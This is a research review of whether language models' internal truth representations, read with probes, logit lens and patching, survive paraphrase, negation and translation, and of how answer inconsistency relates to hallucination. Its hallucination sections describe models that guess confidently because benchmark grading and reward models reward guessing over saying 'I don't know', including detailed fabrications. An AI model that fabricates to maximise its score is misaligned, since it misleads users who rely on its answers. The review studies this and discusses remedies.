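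A signal that represents truth should at least handle simple negation correctly. A model with imperfect beliefs could still misjudge a few complicated statements. But a signal that is reliably wrong whenever a sentence contains "not" tracks whether two things go together, rather than whether the sentence is true. By that standard, the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do not contain beliefs about where cities are. The middle layers handle negation correctly for simple facts, but that alone does not show that the model uses these signals as beliefs.

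## Do internal representations of truth survive unfamiliar wording?

Researchers usually look for truth directions with short, plainly worded statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to the internal signal of truth when the wording becomes unusual. The signal weakened in most of their models, and they argue that this is probably a major reason why models' answers change with the wording. The weakening is well supported, but there is much less evidence that it causes contradictory answers, and their results on negation count against that explanation.

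### Answers that change with a paraphrase

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, measured only how paraphrasing affects models' answers. Two models answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark at temperature 0, once in the original wording and once in a paraphrase written by the other model. The answer options stayed the same.

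| Model | Question set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Easy (300 questions) | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge (299) | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Easy (300) | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge (299) | 75% | 69% |

Most of the changed answers went from right to wrong, but a minority went from wrong to right. A drop in accuracy measures only the difference between the two:

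drop = (number of answers that became wrong − number that became right)/number of questions

A 6-point drop in accuracy on 300 questions could mean that 18 answers became wrong and none became right, or that 40 became wrong and 22 became right. A model in the second case would be much less consistent. *The Wording Effect* (2026) distinguishes these cases by reporting the two kinds of change separately.

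Some of the drop may be unrelated to the models' knowledge. Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that added or omitted information despite automatic checks, and a model is not inconsistent if its answer changes because the question did. The models may also have seen the original questions in training. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports smaller effects on another benchmark, TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.7% after paraphrasing, the largest change among 11 models and settings.

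### How Haller and colleagues tested the knowledge behind the answers

When the wording changes, a model might lose its knowledge of a fact, or it might keep the knowledge but fail to use it. Haller and colleagues call the first brittle knowledge and the second brittle performance. To tell them apart, they examined ten models: four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four OLMo models and two Gemma 3 models. The statements came from four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) are multiple-choice benchmarks, so the researchers paired each question with one of its answer options and asked whether the answer was correct.

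They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. For a text *u* with tokens *u*₁ to *u*_N,

PPL(*u*) = exp{−(1/*N*) [log *P*(*u*₁) + log *P*(*u*₂ | *u*₁) + ... + log *P*(*u*_N | *u*₁, ..., *u*_{N−1})]}

Perplexity is the exponential of the average pretraining loss per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

Perplexity is a proxy for distance from the training data, which most developers do not publish. OLMo's training data are public, so Haller and colleagues could test the proxy by counting how often six-token sequences from each version of True-False occur in the data and comparing the counts with OLMo's perplexity. The correlation was −0.69, so rarer text tended to have higher perplexity. But the reported degrees of freedom imply only 12 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and −0.9.

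The researchers then used AUROC to measure how well three methods separated true statements from false ones. Two were probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), uses the model's own stated judgment. The prompt gives six worked examples and then asks the model to choose between "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect". The score is *P*(A)/(*P*(A) + *P*(B)).

Most earlier studies trained a probe on ordinary statements and tested it on unusual ones. If such a probe fails, the model may still represent truth, but along a different direction. Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. A low AUROC then means that even a probe trained on that kind of text could not reliably separate true statements from false ones.

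One weakness of this test is that it applies each probe to the altered text only at the layer that worked best on the original text. A model may need more layers to interpret a garbled sentence, in which case the signal could be clear a few layers later.

### The decline

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how each kind of rewriting affected the probes on this dataset.

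| Rewriting | What it does | Perplexity | AUROC of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Changes, adds or deletes 1 to 5 characters | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| Punctuation noise | Inserts a stray mark every 5 to 25 characters | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| "Yoda" word order | Rearranges clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| Translation | Machine-translates into French or Spanish | No measurable rise | Falls more sharply |
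| Negation | Adds "not", which reverses the correct label | No change | No change |

Haller and colleagues also tested the probe on only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark test. The probe separated true from false answers better on these questions than on the full set, but its AUROC fell at a similar rate on both as perplexity rose. A correct answer to the standard wording is therefore no sign that the signal will survive a change of wording. However, the researchers did not repeat the benchmark on the altered questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's answers changed where the signal weakened.

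The decline also varied by model. To summarize it, the paper fits a straight line to AUROC against perplexity and reports the slope, so a more negative number means a faster decline:

| Model | Neural-network probe, True-False | P(True), True-False | Neural-network probe, MMLU | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
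| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The Gemma figures don't support Haller and colleagues' conclusion that truth representations degrade in every model. Gemma-3-4B's slope with the neural-network probe is within about one standard error of zero on all four datasets. Neither Gemma model shows a decline on MMLU with any of the three methods.

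### What the slopes can and cannot show

These slopes are most plausibly percentage points of AUROC lost per unit of perplexity, although the paper does not state this and calls them "standardized". In a regression with one predictor, standardizing both variables makes the slope equal to their correlation, which cannot go below −1, so a slope of −5.30 is impossible. It also can't be the change in AUROC per standard deviation of perplexity, because AUROC only runs from 0 to 1.

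If so, comparisons between topics and models are hard to interpret. An edit that adds 0.69 to the average loss per token doubles the perplexity, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40. If AUROC falls by 10 points in both cases, the slope is −2 points per unit of perplexity for the text that started at 5 and −0.5 for the text that started at 20. Text that was more familiar before the edit will therefore look less robust, even if AUROC falls by the same amount.

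This may explain why topics with lower perplexity were not more robust and sometimes declined sharply, which surprised Haller and colleagues. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B and the neural-network probe.

| MMLU topic | Slope | AUROC on original text | Perplexity of original text | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | −2.25 | 0.77 | 5.0 | 111 |
| High school world history | −2.04 | 0.83 | 8.5 | 238 |
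| Marketing | −0.79 | 0.91 | 15.4 | 27 |
| Sociology | −0.57 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 22 |
| Electrical engineering | −0.20 | 0.64 | 19.3 | 19 |
| Virology | −0.05 | 0.59 | 15.2 | 22 |

The paper suggests that more training data is doubtful to help, because familiarity is only weakly linked to robustness. That conclusion is premature if the scale produces the pattern. Another reason virology looks robust is that its AUROC of 0.59 is already close to chance and has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of model sizes for this reason, but kept topics with the same problem. Marketing and sociology are better examples of robust knowledge because their scores started high and declined slowly.

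The choice of topics also affects the MMLU slopes. Llama-3.1-8B has a slope of −1.76 in the comparison between datasets, but in the comparison with correctly answered questions, its slope is −0.53 for the full set and −0.67 for the correct ones. According to the appendix, the first comparison used only 11 of the 57 topics. These are described as representative, but they include three history topics with very long questions and some of the steepest slopes in the benchmark. The average topic slope is −1.06 for those 11 and −0.79 for all 57, so the selection accounts for at least part of the difference. MMLU's rank as the least robust dataset may depend on this selection.

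These problems partly spare the effect of model size, because the two methods can be compared within one model, where perplexity has the same scale. On True-False, the probe's AUROC fell more slowly than P(True)'s in Llama-3.1-8B, but about four times as fast as P(True)'s in the 70B version. The choice of layers may explain this. In all but the smallest model, the researchers tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth-from-last layer and the last layer. In a 70B Llama model, which has 80 layers, that leaves out everything between layers 28 and 72, where the signal may well be clearest.

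The 70B result counts against the claim that brittle representations cause brittle answers. Of the three Llama models in the table, the 70B version had the fastest decline in the signal the probe read, yet its stated judgments held up best. Those judgments must depend on other information inside the model, or on processing that begins only when the prompt asks for a judgment.

### Damaged text, translation and negation

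A typo can remove information needed to judge a statement. Changing one letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into the false statement "Tehran is in Iraq", but the dataset would still label it true, and no model could recover the original from the altered sentence alone. The statements are short and can contain up to five random changes, so some of the drop in AUROC must come from this kind of damage. Testing people on the same altered statements would show how much, but Haller and colleagues did not do this.

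Many typos do less damage. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, found components that become especially active when a text contains typos and appear to repair them from context. Those in the middle layers do most of the repair that depends on the wider context. If the model finishes a repair after the layer the probe reads, the probe may miss a signal that later layers can use. Typos can't explain the whole decline, though, because stray punctuation also lowered the AUROC, even though it doesn't change any letters.

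The translation results conflict with the theory that unfamiliarity drives the decline. Translation into French and Spanish barely changed perplexity but reduced probe performance more than the other changes did, so perplexity does not predict the loss. The translations may contain mistakes, or the models may represent facts less clearly in those languages.

Negation is the change most relevant to contradictions. Negating statements changed neither their perplexity nor the AUROC of the probes, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True), the model's own judgment of whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier probes failed on negation because of how researchers had trained them, and that the underlying representations are robust. If that is right, a loss of representation cannot explain why models so often contradict themselves when a question contains "not".

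However, a probe trained only on negated statements can get a perfect score by detecting association, because the true statements pair things that don't belong together. The result therefore shows that the association between Paris and France remains detectable in negated statements, but not that the model represents "Paris is not in France" as false. A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together would have to distinguish truth from association.

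The model may therefore make errors on negated statements because it represents the fact stably but fails to combine it with the word "not". That would still be a fault in the model's internal processing, but not the collapse of knowledge that Haller and colleagues describe.

### When the surrounding text is unfamiliar

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the test statements the same and changed the text before them. They asked 21 open models whether true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, false or neither, then asked again after inserting 100 other statements into the prompt. Some came from fiction that the models had probably seen in training, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk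 is located in Jamoates."

The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted at first but not afterwards. The table gives the median across the models.

| Inserted statements | Retraction rate, cities | Retraction rate, word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, with letter patterns like those of the real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names, with letter patterns like those of fiction | 53% | 67% |
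| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, only statements true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements were thus more disruptive than familiar ones, at least on these two subjects. When the model retracted an answer, it may have switched from "true" to "neither", which is not a direct contradiction. Such a switch could partly be a reaction to the kind of text in the prompt, a page of statements about places that don't exist.

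In a parallel experiment with probes, the retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Dies and colleagues took the activations for each statement on its own, rather than putting the 100 statements into the prompt, and retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The activations of the test statements were therefore the same before and after. The low rates show that relabelling hardly moves the probe's boundary, but they don't show that the model's representation of a fact would survive the prompt that changed its answer.

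Another study did record activations in context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B and followed it through prewritten conversations. For each yes-or-no question *q*, they compared the probe's score φ for the factual answer *a*⁺ with its score for the other answer *a*⁻:

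margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

A negative margin means that the model represents the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. In a conversation where the model appeared to make claims about the spiritual power of chakras, the margin turned negative for questions on that subject but stayed positive for basic science, although the questions had not changed.

Internal representations can thus reverse along with a model's expressed views. The experiment does not show which change causes the other, and both may occur because the conversation cues the model to play a role. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing the activations along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a direction that influences answers in one context may not do so in another.

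### Where the wrong answer appears

If brittle knowledge caused a wrong answer, the wrong content should already appear in the layers where the model retrieves the fact. Researchers can look for it with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to get the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) used it on questions that LLaMA2-7B and the small model BLOOM-560M answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. LLaMA2 often had the right answer in English in its middle layers, but lost it in the last few layers while converting it into the other language. For example, when LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" ranked highest in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto.

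This seems to conflict with Haller and colleagues' finding that translation damages the internal signal of truth. The two studies used different models, and one tested recall of an answer while the other tested judgment of a finished statement. Still, a weak truth signal in translated statements does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the facts.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives an example within one language. It tested Llama-3.2-3B on counting repeated tokens, using five phrasings of the instruction. The correct answer was 10.

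| Phrasing | Number that the logit lens reads before layer 26 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

The first two phrasings led to the same internal number but different answers. With "tally", the internal number was wrong but the answer was right. The number read with the logit lens is therefore evidently not enough to predict the model's answer. The study places the trigger for the wrong answer, 14, before layer 26, so the activations for the first two phrasings must differ in some way that the logit lens does not detect.

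In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a model's later layers increasingly favored the correct answer when the model was given the original question, but shifted toward a wrong answer when it was given a paraphrase. This comparison shows where in the model the two runs diverge, but not which difference between them caused the error.

### Experiments that change the representation

An intervention provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers of each model with a simple linear formula:

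*h*_N ≈ *W* *h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*ₙ is the activation at a late layer *n* and *h*_N is the estimate of the final one. They fitted *W* and *b* on questions that the model already answered correctly. Bypassing the last layers raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, and made the answers more consistent across languages. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples raised LLaMA2's accuracy by less than a point and lowered BLOOM's, so the examples alone don't explain the gain. For some facts, then, the error arose after retrieval, but the shortcut reduced the number of errors by only about 15% in each model.

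Other work on translation also suggests that when a model's answers differ between languages, the cause is not necessarily missing knowledge. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reduced inconsistency across languages in one model by adding vectors to its activations. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) raised both accuracy and consistency by adding the subject's English name to prompts in other languages, which would not help much if the model didn't know the fact. *PolyFact* (2026) cites several such studies as evidence for the same conclusion.

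Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 12B questions in English and tried to make its answers match those it gave in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Changing the model's activations brought the answers closer in eight of nine comparisons. So did telling the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the relevant group, which worked best overall. The model evidently had both sets of answers available, and the language of the prompt influenced which it gave. But many of the questions, such as those about the nationality of someone with two citizenships, had several valid answers, so different answers did not necessarily contradict each other.

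*Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the claim about paraphrases. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the same task with differently worded instructions. They used probes on the model's components, mostly attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), to predict whether two wordings would produce the same answer. They then shifted the outputs of the most predictive components toward their average output on consistent cases. The table shows the results for a task in which the model judges whether two sentences have the same meaning.

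| Change to the model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 5.4 points |
| Shift selected components | 68.6% | 4.5 points |
| Shift the same number of random components | 61.5% | 10.9 points |
| Shift in a random direction | 64.5% | 6.2 points |
| Fine-tune instead | 80.1% | 2.4 points |

The random shifts made the model less consistent, so both the components and the direction matter. This is causal evidence that internal activations affect sensitivity to wording, but it does not isolate the role of factual knowledge, because the researchers reworded the instructions, not the content, and their direction represents consistency rather than truth. The standard deviation is also a loose measure, because the model can get different questions right under two wordings and still have the same accuracy. On yes-or-no questions about a text, the shift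 raised accuracy from 46.4% to 57.5%. The initial accuracy was worse than guessing, so the shift may have corrected a bias toward one of the answers.

A direction that carries information about truth may not affect a model's answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separated true from false statements across several domains, including logic, fiction and empirical facts. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while using directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers. If unusual wording weakened the general direction, a probe would detect a loss of truth information that might not affect the output.

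### Evidence that would establish a cause

Haller and colleagues say that other factors may also make answers brittle. Given the experiments so far, unstable representations may well explain some wrong answers to garbled or oddly ordered text, but they don't explain failures on negation well. Many errors across languages seem to arise after the model has retrieved the fact. As recently as July 2026, *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* described earlier findings on sensitivity to paraphrase as largely behavioral, meaning they concern outputs rather than internal mechanisms.

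A direct test would need to measure both the representation and the answer for the same statements, in their original wording and reworded. Researchers would first need to confirm that the rewording preserves the meaning. If losing the representation affects the answers, they should change mainly where the representation weakens, even among facts of similar difficulty.

That would still be a correlation. To test for a cause, researchers could use activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Copying an activation from the first run into the second shows whether that activation is enough to shift the answer from Rome toward Paris. For rewording, the copy would go from a run with the original text into one with the altered text. If *D* is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one,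 the share of the damage that the patch repairs is

repair = (*D*_patched − *D*_altered)/(*D*_original − *D*_altered)

A value near 1 would mean that restoring the activation restores the answer. Copying in the opposite direction should make a correct answer fail.

The patch would have to change only the part of the activation that represents the truth of the statement, before the model starts to answer. Copying everything at the last token of a late layer might just transfer the finished answer, which would reveal nothing about what the model knows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patches can move several correlated variables at once or create activations the model would never produce by itself, and it recommends controls that patch unrelated states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds a useful check by scaling an artificial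 push to the size of the change that occurs naturally. A much larger push may force an answer by a route that the model does not normally use.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) applies a similar standard to a different problem, in which models overlook an unstated practical constraint. It requires evidence that the model has the information, that the information reaches the decision, and that a patch repairs the error. The patch must shift the log-probability gap by more than 1 where the constraint applies, and by no more than 1 where the researchers removed it. This rules out patches that push the model toward the same answer whether or not the constraint applies.

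For contradictions, the test should use pairs such as a statement and its negation. If restoring the truth signal made the two answers consistent, and an equally large change in an unrelated direction did not, unstable representation would be a cause of that contradiction. If the signal was already intact, or the answers still conflicted after it was restored, the fault would lie in a later step. None of the experiments on facts has run this test yet.

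## How is inconsistency related to hallucination?

When a model lacks a fact, it may guess differently each time, giving false answers that contradict each other. Hallucination can also occur without contradiction, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it however the question is worded. Researchers have a much better explanation for the first kind of error than for the second, leaving aside prompts written to induce false answers.

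In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Because these dates conflict, at least two had to be false. All three were, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors that arise in pretraining

The central argument is that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. A model that generated only valid text would give errors zero probability, so its probabilities could be used to tell valid text from errors. If a model's probabilities distinguish the two poorly, the model must also generate errors.

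To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then set up a classification test. Half the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from *E*. The model serves as the classifier, and a string counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The result is

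err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a string generated by the model is an error.
- err_IIV is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong (IIV stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

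The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake, which are errors above the threshold and valid strings at or below it. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. At or below the threshold, the model's total probability differs from the training distribution's by at most δ. Valid strings account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total there, so the rest must fall on errors.

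Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and no date's probability exceeds it. The classifier therefore labels every date an error. This is wrong for the valid half of the test, so err_IIV is 1/2. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is 0. If we ignore "I don't know" as a possible answer, the model must err at least 1 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

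Two samples from this model would give the same date only once in 365 tries, so the model would contradict itself nearly every time someone repeated the question. Greedy decoding would hide this by always choosing the most probable date, but a small change in wording could make a different date the most probable.

The inequality does not explain persistent errors in the same way. If the model put nearly all its probability on one wrong date, that date would lie above the threshold while having no probability in the training distribution. If it did this for many people, δ would be large unless underconfidence elsewhere cancelled it out, and with a large δ the inequality guarantees little. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would lower the loss. Persistent errors therefore mostly need another explanation.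 Kalai and colleagues list falsehoods in the training text and models poorly suited to a task as separate causes of error, and note that post-training can make a model less calibrated.

### Facts that appear only once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many of the facts people ask about were missing from its training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this kind. If 20 of 100 mentions of birthdays concern people whose birthday comes up only once, the chance that the next question concerns someone who has not come up at all is about 20%. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, the bound is

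err ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *sr* is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by *N*, and min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% figure is the limit for very large *N*. With δ = 0, the formula gives 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. The errors also need not fall on the birthdays that appeared once, because a model could memorize all of those and still have no information about people who never appeared.

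The theorem assumes that a chatbot's users ask about the same people as often as the training text mentions them, so the figure also doesn't predict how many errors those users will see. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails.

Some evidence supports the account, but invented references fit it less well. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and these appear many times in training. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), cites experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration. But the same version notes that invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles usually appear several times online, on publishers' servers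 and in their authors' lists of publications. It suggests that neural networks may be a poor way to store such lists. The model itself may also be at fault when it miscounts letters. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably spelled the word out and found one.

For this report's yes-or-no contradictions, the first inequality is no help. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one error, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions with *C* options:

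err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · opt

The term opt is the lowest error rate the model could reach on the classification test with any weights and any threshold. With two options, the model errs at least that often. This bound applies to one question at a time, and it doesn't show whether a model that errs about an albatross will err in the same direction when the question contains "not".

### Why guessing survives later training

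OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to train models to abstain, because abstaining lowers a model's score on the tests developers compete on.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability *c* of being right has an expected score of *c*. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with *c* = 1/365, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point rubric under which an abstention may earn 3 or 4 points and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

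*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends the argument to the reward models used in post-training. If a reward model scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training will push the language model toward detailed fabrications.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalize mistakes and state the penalty in the question. If the instructions tell the model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score of an answer is

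*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at *t* = 0.75 it costs 3.

The 2026 version includes results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction about guessing | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
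| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many false answers. When both models had to guess, they were about equally unreliable. GPT-5-mini's much lower hallucination rate came from withholding answers, not from greater knowledge.

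### Objections to the incentive account

One objection is that the idea is old. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the only new claim is that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues themselves acknowledge earlier work on penalties for wrong answers and say they are not the first to notice the shortcomings of right-or-wrong grading.

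A more serious doubt is whether benchmark scores really cause the guessing. The mathematics describes a test-taker that maximizes its score, but showing that developers turn their models into such test-takers requires separate evidence. Vempala, one of the paper's authors, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title. GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample. OpenAI released it even though it declined most of the SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy as a result, so developers evidently do not always follow the incentive.

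Training experiments support one part of the argument, that rewards influence how much a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The claim that developers chose other rewards because of public benchmarks remains an inference.

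Stating the penalty may not be enough. In the 2026 version, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues also admit that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

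Rewarding models for abstaining should reduce contradictions as well as hallucinations, because "I don't know" doesn't contradict any other answer. But it would work best on guesses, since a model that is confident in a false answer would still give it.

### Persistent errors and prompt-sensitive answers

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured how common the two kinds of error are by asking 16 models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, each in many equivalent ways. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and have at most 30 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026.

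Two measures describe the results. Let *G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*)) be the option that model *G* chooses for question *x* when the prompt has form *p*ᵢ. Ambiguity is the share of the *n* questions in a benchmark for which any two prompts bring different choices:

α = (1/*n*) Σₖ maxᵢⱼ **1**[*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)) ≠ *G*(*p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ))]

The term **1**[...] is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Self-consistency is a score for a single question, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts bring the same choice:

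SC(*x*) = 1 − P[*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*)) ≠ *G*(*p*ⱼ(*x*))]

Ambiguity is a strict measure, since it counts a question as changed if even one of 20 prompts gives a different answer. For self-consistency, Ganesh and colleagues set a threshold of 0.8, which a question reaches if at least 18 of the 20 prompts give the same answer. They call a wrong answer above the threshold a prompt-agnostic error, which corresponds to a persistent error in this report. They call everything below the threshold randomness, including answers that are right on the standard prompt, because another prompt could easily have made them wrong.

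| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ambiguity | Wiki-FACTOR: accuracy | Wiki-FACTOR: ambiguity | Med-HALT: accuracy | Med-HALT: ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 50.3% | 47.1% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 45.7% | 42.0% | 29.0% | 52.3% |

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the two Llama models had almost the same accuracy, about 35%. But across prompts, Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on only 31.0%. The changes barely affected either model's accuracy, which had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across prompts, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

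One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. On the standard prompt, Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct both wrongly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B changed its answer, but Llama3-8B-Instruct did not. Repeating the question this way would have exposed the first model's error but made the second model's error look more trustworthy.

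Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent. The benchmark targets common misconceptions, so this is what one would expect if the models learned falsehoods from the web. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The benchmark's answer is Claudette Colvin, who did so nine months earlier but is much less famous. On Med-HALT, by contrast, many of the unstable answers were numbers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model chose 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the order of the options.

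The results on the two benchmarks are not quite comparable. For TruthfulQA, the researchers only reordered six example questions that came before the real one. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options, so a model that tends to pick the first option would keep changing its answer. Extra prompts can only raise ambiguity, and TruthfulQA had 50 prompts to Med-HALT's 20, so the number of prompts can't explain the difference. Some Med-HALT questions also refer to images that the dataset leaves out, so a model can do little more than guess.

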